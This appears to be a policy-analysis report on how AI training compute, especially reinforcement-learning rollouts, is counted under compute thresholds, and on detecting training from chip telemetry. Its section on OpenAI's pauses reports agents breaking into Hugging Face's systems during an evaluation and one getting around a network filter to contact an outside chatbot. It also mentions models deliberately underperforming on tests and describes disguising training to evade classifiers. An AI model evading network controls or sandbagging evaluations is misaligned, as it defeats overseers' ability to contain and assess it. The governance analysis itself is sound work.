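As reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training compute, leaving rollout generation out of the count can cause an error larger than the permitted 30%. With one rollout in ten kept, generation takes 77% of the FLOP in the reinforcement-learning stage. The error would then exceed 30% once that stage makes up about 30% of all training compute.

For some large models the question has no practical effect yet. Pre-training for Reflection's Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Even if all 80 million rollouts were used in updates, generation and updates would bring the total to 10²⁵ only if the rollouts averaged about 450,000 tokens each.

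### Two ways of estimating

The Commission describes two methods, and a company can choose between them. The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The architecture-based method starts from the model. In its general form, it multiplies the number of forward passes during training by the operations in a full pass, meaning a forward and a backward pass together. For some large dense language models, this becomes the familiar approximation:

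compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Both work well for pre-training, where every forward pass has a backward pass and the chips' workload stays much the same throughout. When a run includes generation, they can err in opposite directions. If "training tokens" means the tokens that enter an update, the second formula leaves out generation. If it means every token the model wrote, the formula counts backward passes that never happened. A correct total needs an additional term of 2 × parameters × generated tokens. Companies may add it, since they can use any method that is accurate enough.

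The hardware-based method counts generation if the company includes the generation hardware. This happens by default in a colocated system, but in a disaggregated system the company has to decide whether to include the generation pool. How the company arranges its chips could therefore affect the reported total, even though the legal question is the same.

A second problem is that the Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation, which is reasonable for pre-training but far too high for most generation. The following estimates for the reinforcement-learning stage of the invented run assume H100 chips with a true utilisation of 10% in generation and 40% in updates.

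| Estimate | Reinforcement-learning stage | With 9.9 × 10²⁴ of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens in updates | 4.8 × 10²² | 9.95 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 × parameters × all generated tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ |
| Update chips only, at 40% | 4.8 × 10²² | 9.95 × 10²⁴ |
| All chips, at 40% throughout | 6.9 × 10²³ | 1.06 × 10²⁵ |
| Each stage with its own operations or utilisation | 2.1 × 10²³ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ |

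The highest estimate for the stage is more than fourteen times the lowest. The Commission asks for the average utilisation achieved, which would be about 12% here and would give the right answer. But common training frameworks report utilisation only for updates, so a company may have no measured figure for generation. A company could also use the wrong statistic, because monitoring tools often report the share of time a chip is busy. A chip that is waiting for its memory to deliver parameters can register as fully busy while doing a tenth of the arithmetic it could do.

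The 6-times formula is also less reliable for long rollouts, because it ignores the part of attention that grows with the length of the text. The Commission says this omission is safe if a model's number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its context. For a context of 128,000 tokens, a twelfth is about 10,700. Every large language model has vastly more parameters than that, so the condition excludes none of them. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, instead compared a twelfth of the context with the width of the model's layers. A model with layers 8,192 numbers wide fails their test at 128,000 tokens.

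### Microsoft's objection

Before the guidelines were final, industry told governments that companies couldn't do this kind of accounting. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to drop the requirement to track compute for synthetic data. According to the register's entry, Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), the paper is from Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent it to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025.

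Microsoft argues that the compute used to generate a dataset has no direct connection to the data in the final training mix, because developers rarely use a whole generated dataset. It also says that isolating the compute behind the portion they do use is "technically infeasible".

The final guidelines, published 25 days later, kept the requirement but addressed the second point. The compute for all the samples counts, so a company doesn't have to isolate the portion it used. It needs only the total for the generation job, and an estimate within 30% is enough. Data from public sources, whose origin a company might be unable to trace, is exempt, and so are failed experiments whose results the developer discards. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final text, lists the 30% margin and the more detailed instructions on synthetic data among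 the changes, but this doesn't show that Microsoft's paper prompted them.

Other parts of Microsoft's paper also weaken its claim. The company prefers compute to data volume as a measure because compute is "readily trackable", and notes that developers have to track training compute anyway, for example to work out energy use. It asks for permission to use robust estimates, which the final text grants.

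The first point is stronger. If a developer generates a trillion tokens and uses a tenth of them, most of the counted compute produced text that the model never saw. The Commission would reply that the selection made the remaining tenth better. This is convincing if the developer picked the best answers, but less so if it simply had more data than it needed. The guidelines also don't make clear whether, if a company trains five models on the same generated text, all the compute used to generate it counts toward each model or only a share.

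The claim of infeasibility is weak for reinforcement learning. The rollouts belong to a particular run, the system records their tokens for the trainer, and the developer knows the size of the model that wrote them. Multiplying the token count by the model size gives an estimate well within the margin for most runs. Microsoft's objection is far stronger for old chat logs, because the answers may come from several model versions and different teams may have filtered them over the years.

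Microsoft also wanted the threshold raised to 10²⁶ FLOP. The invented run would then be far too small for these questions to affect its status, but they would matter again for a model ten times larger.

### The United States

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, traces this history. The order addressed models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. It used compute to identify candidates for closer scrutiny.

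According to the same article, there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute at the time of writing. Estimates usually covered only the final pre-training run and left out fine-tuning and other later work. By that convention, the invented run would total 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which excludes both rollout generation and the updates. The article lists the EU AI Act and California's SB 1047 as exceptions to this practice.

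The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill set a separate compute threshold for later training. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have produced a new covered model with its own obligations, while fine-tuning it with less would have produced a derivative of the original.

Whether generating rollouts counts as training matters more under a fine-tuning threshold, because pre-training no longer dominates the total. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁵ FLOP on updates and trains on one rollout in ten. Generating the rollouts takes another 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fine-tuning is far below SB 1047's limit if only updates count and well above it if generation counts too. In the European example, including generation changed the total by less than 2%.

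The article also treats fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as needing far less compute than pre-training. That was a fair description of most models at the time, but Beam's reinforcement learning probably used more chip time than its pre-training. A convention that excludes everything after pre-training would now miss a much larger share of training.

Whether rollouts count as training under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 depends on how each text defines the compute it counts, so the answer can't be inferred from the revoked order, the vetoed bill or the European guidelines. Wording that refers only to compute used to "train" a model would leave this unclear. If the text named reinforcement learning, the updates would count, and a regulator would have a good argument for counting generation too, since the method can't work without it.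 A developer could still reply that generating text isn't training. To remove the doubt, a legislature would have to mention the generation of training data, as recital 111 does, and state whether discarded samples count.

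## Proposed counting rules, and rules that need no count

An explicit rule on rollouts would need a test that tells training apart from other computation. Erben and colleagues propose one in their study for the Joint Research Centre. Everything counts by default, and a developer who is unsure about a particular computation answers two questions:

1. Does it directly update the final model's parameters?
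2. Does it create model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state?

The computation counts if either answer is yes. The first question covers updates. The second covers work that changes no parameters but produces data, labels or probabilities suited to the model's current state. Examples in the study include self-play, distillation from a teacher's probabilities, and active learning, in which the developer picks training data based on the model's current performance. Erben and colleagues reason that such outputs are hard to reuse for another model. They exclude the compute used to produce a standard dataset because many models could learn from it.

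### Self-play and preference tuning

Erben and colleagues apply the test to AlphaGo Zero, whose self-play clearly counts as training. The current network and its search produced each position, and the next update used it. The researchers argue that these positions would lose much of their value if used to train a different model. Almost all of the program's compute therefore counts as training.

The other case is Tülu 405B, an open language model from the research institute AllenAI. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the better answer in each pair becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. It has six steps:

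1. The developer collects prompts.
2. A pool of outside models answers them, and so does the model itself, as it stands after supervised fine-tuning.
3. Another model, such as GPT-4o, scores the answers.
4. The developer pairs useful answers with less useful ones and drops the rest.
5. A frozen copy of the model, the reference model, computes how probable each remaining answer is.
6. The model in training processes the same pairs, and the trainer updates it.

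Erben and colleagues count only the last two steps. They class the prompts, answers, scores and pairs as reusable data, including the answers the model wrote itself. The reference model's probabilities are of no use for training any other model, so computing them counts.

Step 5 takes 2N FLOP per token and step 6 takes 6N. With N at 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens, the total is about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the compute for the original model. The average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The total excludes writing and scoring the answers, so it understates the compute used by the whole method. But even if the model had written all 150 million tokens itself, that would have added only about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, plus the compute for the dropped answers. Leaving out generation made no practical difference for Tülu, but the same reasoning could leave much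 more compute uncounted in a reinforcement-learning run.

### Which side a rollout falls on

A rollout depends on the model's current parameters, as a self-play game does. But like a DPO answer, it is also text that a developer could store and use to train another model. The two comparisons therefore suggest opposite ways to classify a rollout.

Reusability doesn't separate the cases well. Earlier Go programs learned from the games of human experts, so one player's positions can help train another. Language models also learn from each other's answers, as Meta's 70-billion-parameter chat model did from the company's 405-billion-parameter models. Reuse isn't part of either question. Taken literally, the second question covers the answers that Tülu wrote, since they depended on the model's state when it wrote them.

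A rule based on timing works better. In an annex, Erben and colleagues let developers exclude computation that they could perform at any point without affecting the result of training. DPO answers roughly fit this description because they come from a fixed starting model, so the developer can generate them long before the update. Rollouts don't fit, because the policy gradient is an average over the current model's answers, and training can collapse if the rollouts are too old. The annex also lists reinforcement-learning loops among the processes that count.

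So under the most sensible reading of the study, rollouts count if they are used in an update. A drawback of this reading is that generating answers for rejection-sampling fine-tuning would be exempt, while the same number of forward passes inside a reinforcement-learning loop would count. A developer could also alternate between generating a large batch and training on it for a while, using the new checkpoint to generate each new batch. The study gives no number of updates after which a checkpoint stops being "current". Any such number would be arbitrary, since Song and colleagues found that the size of the updates matters as well as how many there are.

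The timing criterion gives reasonable results for products. When Cursor trains Composer on the current checkpoint's answers within hours of generating them, the compute used to generate the answers it trains on would count. The compute behind a chat log would not count if the developer first decided to train on the log a year later.

It is less clear whether discarded rollouts count. Another reason the annex gives for exclusion is that outputs never serve as inputs to a gradient computation, but it doesn't make clear whether one such reason is enough. If it is, a rollout that the system drops before the update doesn't count. The hypothetical run close to the EU threshold would then stay just below it, whereas the Commission's approach of counting discarded samples puts it just above. The answer might even depend on the order of operations. If the system computes a group's average score before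 it drops some of the rollouts, the dropped rollouts have influenced the gradient through the baseline.

The study also treats judges inconsistently. It counts the inference of a frozen preference model, though not its training, but leaves out GPT-4o's scoring in the DPO case. The timing criterion would resolve this too, because a judge in a reinforcement-learning loop has to score each answer after the current model writes it. If the developer keeps retraining the judge alongside the model, the study's reasoning about adversarial networks, where two models improve each other, suggests that the judge's training counts as well, although the Commission exempts it.

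### The conflict with recital 111

Erben and colleagues leave synthetic data generation out of their count for several reasons. Developers don't count the effort behind human-written text, and an auditor can't easily tell which model wrote a given passage. Some datasets draw on many closed models whose compute nobody has published. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, used 17 models. The compute per useful sample also varies, because one developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best of 100.

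The study concedes that recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. This is a serious problem for a test meant to help implement the Act, and the Commission's guidelines took the opposite approach for private data. The study's reasons are also weak for reinforcement learning, because the developer has a record of every rollout. The study lists reasoning-focused training as an open problem that needs more technical detail before anyone can give definitive guidance.

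### The 20% rule and the double estimate

A developer wouldn't have to track everything that passes the test. Under the study's significance rule, it could certify that all unreported techniques together take less than 20% of total training compute, and leave them out unless the authority asks for them. In the hypothetical run, generation takes 1.6% of the total, so the developer could omit it whatever the answers to the two questions.

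If the developer trains on one rollout in ten, generation would exceed the 20% allowance once the reinforcement-learning stage made up 26% of all training compute. If the developer trains on every rollout, the stage would have to make up 80%.

The 20% allowance is based on measurement error. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on hardware and one on the model's parameters, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The geometric mean of two such estimates is about 1.18 times the lower one, and they rounded the 18% up to 20%. But measurement error can raise or lower the total, whereas leaving compute out always lowers it. A developer that used the whole allowance could report 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that took 1.25 × 10²⁵.

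The study proposes requiring both estimates for every model and using their mean. A large gap between them would alert the regulator, because the hardware estimate includes everything the chips did. This comparison would be useful for reinforcement learning, where the parameter formula can leave out generation entirely.

The main text specifies the geometric mean and the annex the harmonic mean. The two means differ by less than 2% when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4. For the reinforcement-learning stage of the hypothetical run, however, the lowest estimate was 4.8 × 10²² FLOP and the highest 6.9 × 10²³, which gives a geometric mean of 1.8 × 10²³ and a harmonic mean of 9.0 × 10²². The geometric mean is close to the correct figure of 2.1 × 10²³ only because the errors in the two estimates happen to offset each other. Asking for generated tokens and update tokens separately would be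 simpler than averaging two wrong totals.

### Narrower and broader counts

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI companies, published guidance on measuring training compute in 2024. Erben and colleagues used it as a baseline because several leading developers had agreed on it, but thought it needed additions to cover "cumulative" compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object that the guidance leaves a loophole for distillation, because a developer can train a strong model with little compute on a teacher model's outputs without counting the compute that went into the teacher.

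They also criticise counts that cover only end-to-end training. It isn't clear whether such a count would include rollouts. The model generates them during the training run, which can't proceed without them, but a developer could argue that only the updates are training.

Casper and colleagues would instead count all the compute a developer uses upstream of the final system, including compute for creating data, training teacher models, recomputing intermediate results and running branches that the developer later abandons. They want to prevent gaming, since any exclusion gives developers a reason to move work into the excluded category. Under this rule, the compute for a rollout counts whether or not the trainer uses the rollout, and so does the compute for the judge that scores it.

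Their main example of hidden compute is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained partly on outputs from R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out R1's training, which they say makes the project look far cheaper than it was. But judging by DeepSeek's published chip-hours, including R1 would raise the total by only about 5%. The loophole could still matter a great deal for a small model trained on the outputs of a very large one.

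A broad count replaces the line between training and inference with one between development and everything else. Casper and colleagues accept that some basic research will be hard to assign to a particular model. Product loops raise a similar difficulty, because one version's answers to customers contribute to the development of the next version if the developer trains on them.

Two exemptions still depend on where a resource came from or what the work is for. Resources that anyone can download for free don't count, although a regulator might include those the developer released within, say, the previous six months. Work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, is also exempt. A reinforcement-learning run can mix criminal requests with coding problems, so the developer would have to work out how much of the generation compute went to each prompt.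 Erben and colleagues advise against exemptions for safety work because such work can also make a model more capable.

The drawback of the broad rule is that it creates more paperwork and gives regulators more sensitive information. Casper and colleagues want an itemised report that describes each activity, shows the calculation and justifies every estimate and exemption. For rollouts, the entry could be one line giving the model's size and the number of tokens generated.

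### A minimum for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, look for ways a developer could build a more capable model without crossing a threshold. One is to train a model just below the limit and then fine-tune it heavily. The US executive order, which was still in force when they wrote, didn't make clear whether fine-tuning counted. They propose to count it only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. This would exempt the many people who make small changes to open models. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

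The 15% comes from a scaling law for pre-training. Pistillo and Villalobos take a 2% fall in the loss as the smallest improvement that is statistically clear, and calculate how much more compute it requires:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more, which they round up. They treat reinforcement learning from human feedback as fine-tuning but don't address rollouts, and counting rollouts could put a model over the limit. In the earlier example of a company that modifies an open model, the updates alone take 10% of the original compute, so none of the fine-tuning would count. Including generation raises the total to 42%, and all of it would count. When a developer trains on one rollout in ten, including generation changes the result whenever the updates take between 3.5% and 15% of the original compute.

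A limit based on pre-training also fits reasoning models poorly. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50% and 95%. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning during use, but o1 learned to reason that way in a training stage that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so the 15% rule would have ignored that stage.

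Pistillo and Villalobos would also adjust the threshold for other shortcuts. It would fall by up to a factor of ten for a student model trained on a teacher's outputs, and a student whose teacher was above the threshold would always be covered, even if the developer never released the teacher. They would also account for compute used in deployment. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP per request. If the developer let it use 10¹⁴, it would count as a model trained with 10²⁶. The developer could then cross the threshold by changing a setting, without updating the model's weights. When reinforcement learning teaches a model to use long reasoning, the same gain could count twice, once through the rollouts and again through the longer answers that users receive.

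### Why a plain sum can mislead

All these rules produce a total, and Epoch AI objects that this treats every operation as equally valuable. DeepSeek's R1-Zero solved 10% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition before reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 steps of it. That stage probably used less than 4% as much compute as the base model's pre-training, so it added little to the total, but it changed the model a great deal.

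A sum also misses work done before the first rollout. Generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, according to Epoch AI, which calls this an extreme case. The developers of Kimi K2 used models to create whole training environments, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. The two questions in the JRC study would probably exclude both as reusable, even though the quality of an environment affects how much a model learns from each rollout.

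A counting rule could weight each kind of compute differently. For example, a rollout used in an update might count for more than a discarded one, and a token of reasoning training for more than a token of pre-training. But nobody knows the right weights, and they probably depend on each other, since reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model. Developers could also dispute every weight. Epoch AI therefore sees compute as a way to decide which models deserve a closer look, not as a measure of what they can do.

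The proposals treat rollouts and teachers as follows:

| Rule | Rollout used in an update | Discarded rollout | Training of a teacher model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JRC study, Erben and colleagues | Counts | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Commission guidelines | Probably counts | Probably counts | Doesn't count |
| Frontier Model Forum | Unclear | Unclear | Doesn't count |
| Casper and colleagues | Counts | Counts | Counts |
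| Pistillo and Villalobos | Unclear | Unclear | Lowers the threshold for the student |

### Spending and company size

A regulator could limit spending instead of counting operations. Erben and colleagues put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million. Compute gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 each year, so the same sum would buy roughly 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP three years later, and the regulator would have to keep adjusting the limit. There is also no standard for whether to include costs such as salaries and failed experiments. Erben and colleagues consider a cost threshold workable but see little advantage in it.

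Casper and colleagues want thresholds for both cost and compute, and crossing either one would trigger the duties. Data written by people is expensive but uses no compute, while data generated by models is cheap but uses a lot of it. A developer who switches from one to the other to stay below one threshold therefore risks crossing the other threshold.

But a limit on the cost of training a model still requires a definition of training. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models whose training compute cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, so someone would have had to decide whether to include the hardware used for generation. That decision would matter even more than it does with a FLOP limit, because developers pay for chip time rather than FLOP. In the hypothetical run that keeps one rollout in ten, generation would account for about 93% of the cost of the reinforcement-learning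 stage if all chips had the same hourly price.

Only a trigger based on the whole company avoids the need to separate training from inference. Epoch AI suggests regulation at the level of organisations for this reason. A threshold for total research spending would still require a company like Cursor to separate research from serving customers, but a revenue threshold wouldn't. Once a company passed the revenue threshold, the duties would cover its models however it had made them.

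The weakness is that revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A revenue limit would cover a large company with only modest models and might miss a small one with a dangerous model. Distillation makes the second case more likely. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a team of six developed Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on answers from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. A start-up of that size would fall below any plausible revenue limit. A company could also split the work among several legal entities, which is why Casper and colleagues treat formal partners as a single developer.

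### Total compute held

The revoked US executive order also had a trigger based on hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), companies that hosted computing clusters had to report those with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second and network links above 100 gigabits per second. Reaching that peak speed takes about 101,000 Nvidia H100s at their 16-bit speed. The authorities didn't need to know what the chips were running, so the rule applied equally to pre-training, rollouts and chatbots.

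It could miss large training runs, though. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁵ operations in less than three days. A cluster a tenth of that size would take 29 days and would never have to be reported. A limit low enough to catch the smaller cluster would also cover many clusters used only to serve customers or run scientific simulations.

Separate pools make the problem worse if the rule applies to each cluster individually, since a developer could spread the generation hardware over several sites, each below the limit. Counting all the chips a company owns or rents would prevent this, but would miss cases like *INTELLECT-2*, where volunteers supplied most of the compute.

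Hardware is easier to find than a training run. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could map large clusters from company announcements, chip sales, energy use and satellite images. They note that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would depend on other governments for much of this information. The map would show regulators which companies to question, but not whether a company has trained a dangerous model.

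### Measured capability

Testing the finished model addresses the concern about dangerous capabilities more directly than a count does. A model that can help someone carry out a cyberattack is dangerous regardless of how many rollouts its developer generated. *Beyond Training* describes several proposals based on such tests, including one that would classify models by their performance in four cognitive domains.

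Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator can't use capability tests to get a warning before training begins, because there is no model to test yet. Test results also vary with the wording of the prompt, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. The version the regulator tests may differ from the one users get, especially in a product loop like Cursor's.

The result also depends on how much inference the testers allow. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi notes that smaller models with extended reasoning can outperform models 14 times larger running at standard settings, and therefore proposes requiring companies to declare the largest reasoning budget a single request can use and to test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Companies would also have to log the full reasoning in high-risk applications and show it to auditors on request.

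These measures would work best when a company runs the model on its own servers, because anyone who downloads an open model can set a higher budget. A per-request limit also doesn't limit the total, since an agent may make hundreds of requests to finish one task, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges. The logs may be misleading too, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its answer.

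A capability trigger removes the need to classify rollouts, but regulators lose the early warning that made compute attractive to them. They can combine the two by using planned compute to choose which models to test and the test results to decide which duties apply. An error in counting rollouts would then matter less, because it would affect only whether a model is tested.

### Rules for inference itself

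Another option is to regulate inference directly. *Beyond Training* rates the readiness of twenty ways to do this. Fifteen rely on technology that at least one large provider already uses, such as counting the tokens in each request, limiting how many requests a customer can make, controlling which tools an agent can use, and shutting down a deployment. Proving cryptographically which model produced an answer still needs years of research, and the paper classes monitoring energy use per request as speculative.

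In these ratings, "currently deployable" means only that the technology exists, not that a regulator could rely on it. The paper found none of the twenty adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. The ratings come mostly from one person. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was more cautious about the other two.

The paper says the EU's threshold does not cover inference. This is true of inference for customers, but recital 111 does cover inference that generates training data, so the regulation of training and the regulation of inference already overlap. An inference rule that applied to all of a company's chips would cover rollouts whether or not they were classed as training.

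Most of the twenty mechanisms wouldn't reach that far, because they work at the point where an outside customer connects to a provider. A developer that generates tokens on its own hardware needn't go through that point. A rate limit on customers wouldn't slow its reinforcement-learning run, and a customer identity check wouldn't help when the developer is the customer. Token counting would carry over best. The developer could record how many tokens its inference engines generate for any purpose, and multiplying that number by 2N gives the approximate FLOP. But the developer would control those records, so a regulator would need some way to check them.

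### OpenAI's two pauses

Two pauses that OpenAI announced in the summer of 2026 covered different activities. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). By 25 September, it had announced a broader pause on "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026).

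What the August pause covered depended on the purpose of the computation. It stopped rollouts and updates in certain training runs, but the same models could still generate text for other purposes. What the September pause covered depended mainly on which model was running and whether it could use tools, so OpenAI didn't have to decide whether a particular forward pass belonged to training.

The incidents behind the pauses may explain why the scope widened, although this is an inference and not OpenAI's stated reason. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking skills, not a training run. The Press Trust of India traces the September pause to an agent in a training run that got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead links it to agents that probed US government websites over the summer. In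 each case the harm or risk came from what an agent did while generating output, so stopping only the updates would have left that risk in place.

A pause defined this way is expensive and also stops safety evaluations that need tools. Somebody still has to decide which models are among the most capable and what counts as a tool. OpenAI can make those decisions because it knows which model each of its chips is running and what that model can connect to. An outside inspector would first have to find this out.

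## Classifying workloads from power and chip telemetry

An outside inspector who can't rely on an operator's word can use workload classification, which infers what kind of computation a chip or cluster is running from signals such as power draw, temperature, memory use and network traffic. In a reinforcement-learning run, many of the chips may run only forward passes, so the inspector can misjudge what the cluster is for even if a classifier labels each chip correctly.

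### Cloud companies and treaties

The idea of having cloud companies classify workloads goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that they check whether developers were reporting their large training runs. Many developers rent their chips, and the company that owns the chips can tell roughly what they are doing without reading a customer's code or data. It already records which hardware each customer uses and for how long, for billing, and it often monitors power and network traffic to keep the machines running. Under the proposal, the company would ask any customer with enough hardware for a large training run what it planned to do, compare the answer with an automated classifier's output, and investigate if the two disagreed or the classifier's result was uncertain.

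Their scheme sorts AI work into four stages: design, training, enhancement and deployment. It puts reinforcement learning under enhancement and inference under deployment, so a rollout fits both stages. They expected the stages to differ in scale, with enhancement needing less data than pre-training. That was true of most models in 2024, but two years later Reflection used more chips for Beam's reinforcement learning than for its pre-training.

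Heim and colleagues also doubted that existing classifiers were accurate enough. One had told AI workloads apart with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but researchers had mostly generated the data for such classifiers themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false positive meant reporting a customer to a regulator.

The distinction could matter even more in international agreements, where it could determine whether a chip's work is legal. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite a proposal by Scher and colleagues that would restrict or prohibit training above certain compute thresholds while allowing inference. If rollouts counted as inference under such an agreement, a country could do most of the computation for a reinforcement-learning run on chips that the limit doesn't cover.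 But if inspectors treated all inference as suspect, companies would have little practical freedom to serve customers, even though the agreement allows it.

### What an update looks like from outside

Training on a token takes about three times as much energy as a forward pass alone, because it adds a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari regard this as a physical constraint that an operator can't remove without giving up the training. But a power sensor measures energy per second, so a chip that runs forward passes on three times as many tokens per second can draw as much power as one that trains.

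Prefill, in which the model reads its input in parallel, comes closest to training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and in 101 of them the amount of arithmetic per byte of memory traffic fell within the range for training. Many of these were prefill. Token-by-token decoding stayed outside the range, so a rollout that is one long written solution looks least like training. An agent's rollout looks more like training because it has prefill after every turn.

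The optimizer step is easier to recognise. Memory bandwidth limits this step as well, so the arithmetic units do little work and the chip's current drops briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this drop was the most distinctive feature of training.

Combining gradients also produces regular bursts of traffic between update chips. The traffic within generation hardware looks much as it would when serving customers.

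In large synchronous training runs, computation and communication alternate about once a second, and the whole cluster's power draw rises and falls with them. Generation should not show this regular pattern, because rollouts start and finish at different times. Its power draw can follow a much slower cycle, though, because some systems pause generation whenever new parameters arrive. In RadixArk's run with GLM-5.2, these pauses came every few minutes.

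The two pools of a disaggregated reinforcement-learning run should therefore look quite different:

| Sign of an update | Update hardware | Generation hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic of the backward pass | Yes | No, though prefill can look similar |
| Drop in current during the optimizer step | Yes | No |
| Exchange of gradients between chips | Yes | No |
| Power rhythm of about one cycle per second | Uncertain, because a step can take minutes | Probably not, but there may be a pause every few minutes |

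### Counters built into the chip

In April 2026, Ansari rated workload classification as ready for use with cooperative cloud customers, but noted that nobody had systematically tested it against evasion. Nor had anyone published a false-positive rate for detecting training from power draw. Several studies from later in 2026 provide figures on evasion and false positives, at least under laboratory conditions.

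Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia chips already provide. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in each direction between the chip and its host computer. Reading them once a second doesn't slow the chip down, whereas a monitor based on a detailed profiling tool can make a workload take 13 to 54 times as long.

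They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop card to Nvidia's B200, with at most eight chips working together. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were something else, such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining or an idle chip. Almost half the training runs (421) were disguised as another kind of work.

The classifier calculates 166 statistics from each 30-second window of readings, such as how much the power varies and how strongly a pattern repeats. Then 400 decision trees vote on whether the chip is training. To test the classifier fairly, Rahman and Tajdari never put windows from the same run in both the training and test data.

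The classifier labelled 98.2% of the windows correctly. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. The paper presents these as results without an adversary, but they come from 1,396 runs, and only 983 runs in the whole dataset were undisguised. Some of the 1,396 must therefore have been disguised.

When training is rare, a false-positive rate of 3.06% can make most flags false. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and 100 of them are training. In an average window, the classifier would flag 99 of those 100 chips and 303 of the other 9,900, so three quarters of the flags would be false. An inspector could wait for several flags in a row, but that helps only if the classifier doesn't repeatedly misclassify the same workload.

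The classifier worked well on chip models it had not been trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. On undisguised workloads, its accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and over 99% for the other.

Disguised training was harder to detect. The researchers tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each. For disguises missing from the classifier's training data, the average detection rate was 95.2%, or 92.2% when the average included disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked. For that last group alone, the rate was between 43% and 87%. The classifier did best when training used several chips at once, detecting at least 99.6% of those disguised workloads.

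All these results depend on genuine counter readings. An operator who controls the machine's software could send false ones, so Rahman and Tajdari want tamper-resistant counters, signed readings and protection for the monitoring program. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) studies signals that might remain useful when an inspector can trust neither the chip nor its host computer, such as changes in timing and memory access delays.

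### The current of a single chip

An inspector can avoid the problem of false readings by attaching a separate sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured its current about 10 million times a second. They recorded 17 open-weight language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, as well as 25 workloads that had nothing to do with AI. Each recording lasted five seconds:

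| Workload | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Inference | 170 |
| Full fine-tuning | 170 |
| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters | 170 |
| Gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each optimizer step | 170 |
| Non-AI work, including an idle chip | 250 |

Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. Labelling everything as training would have scored 55%. A slower sensor would also work, since accuracy was still about 95% with only 38,000 readings a second. But power and electromagnetic signals can also reveal parts of a model's design, and some earlier research even recovered parameters from them, so a developer might object to a probe even if it had no training to hide.

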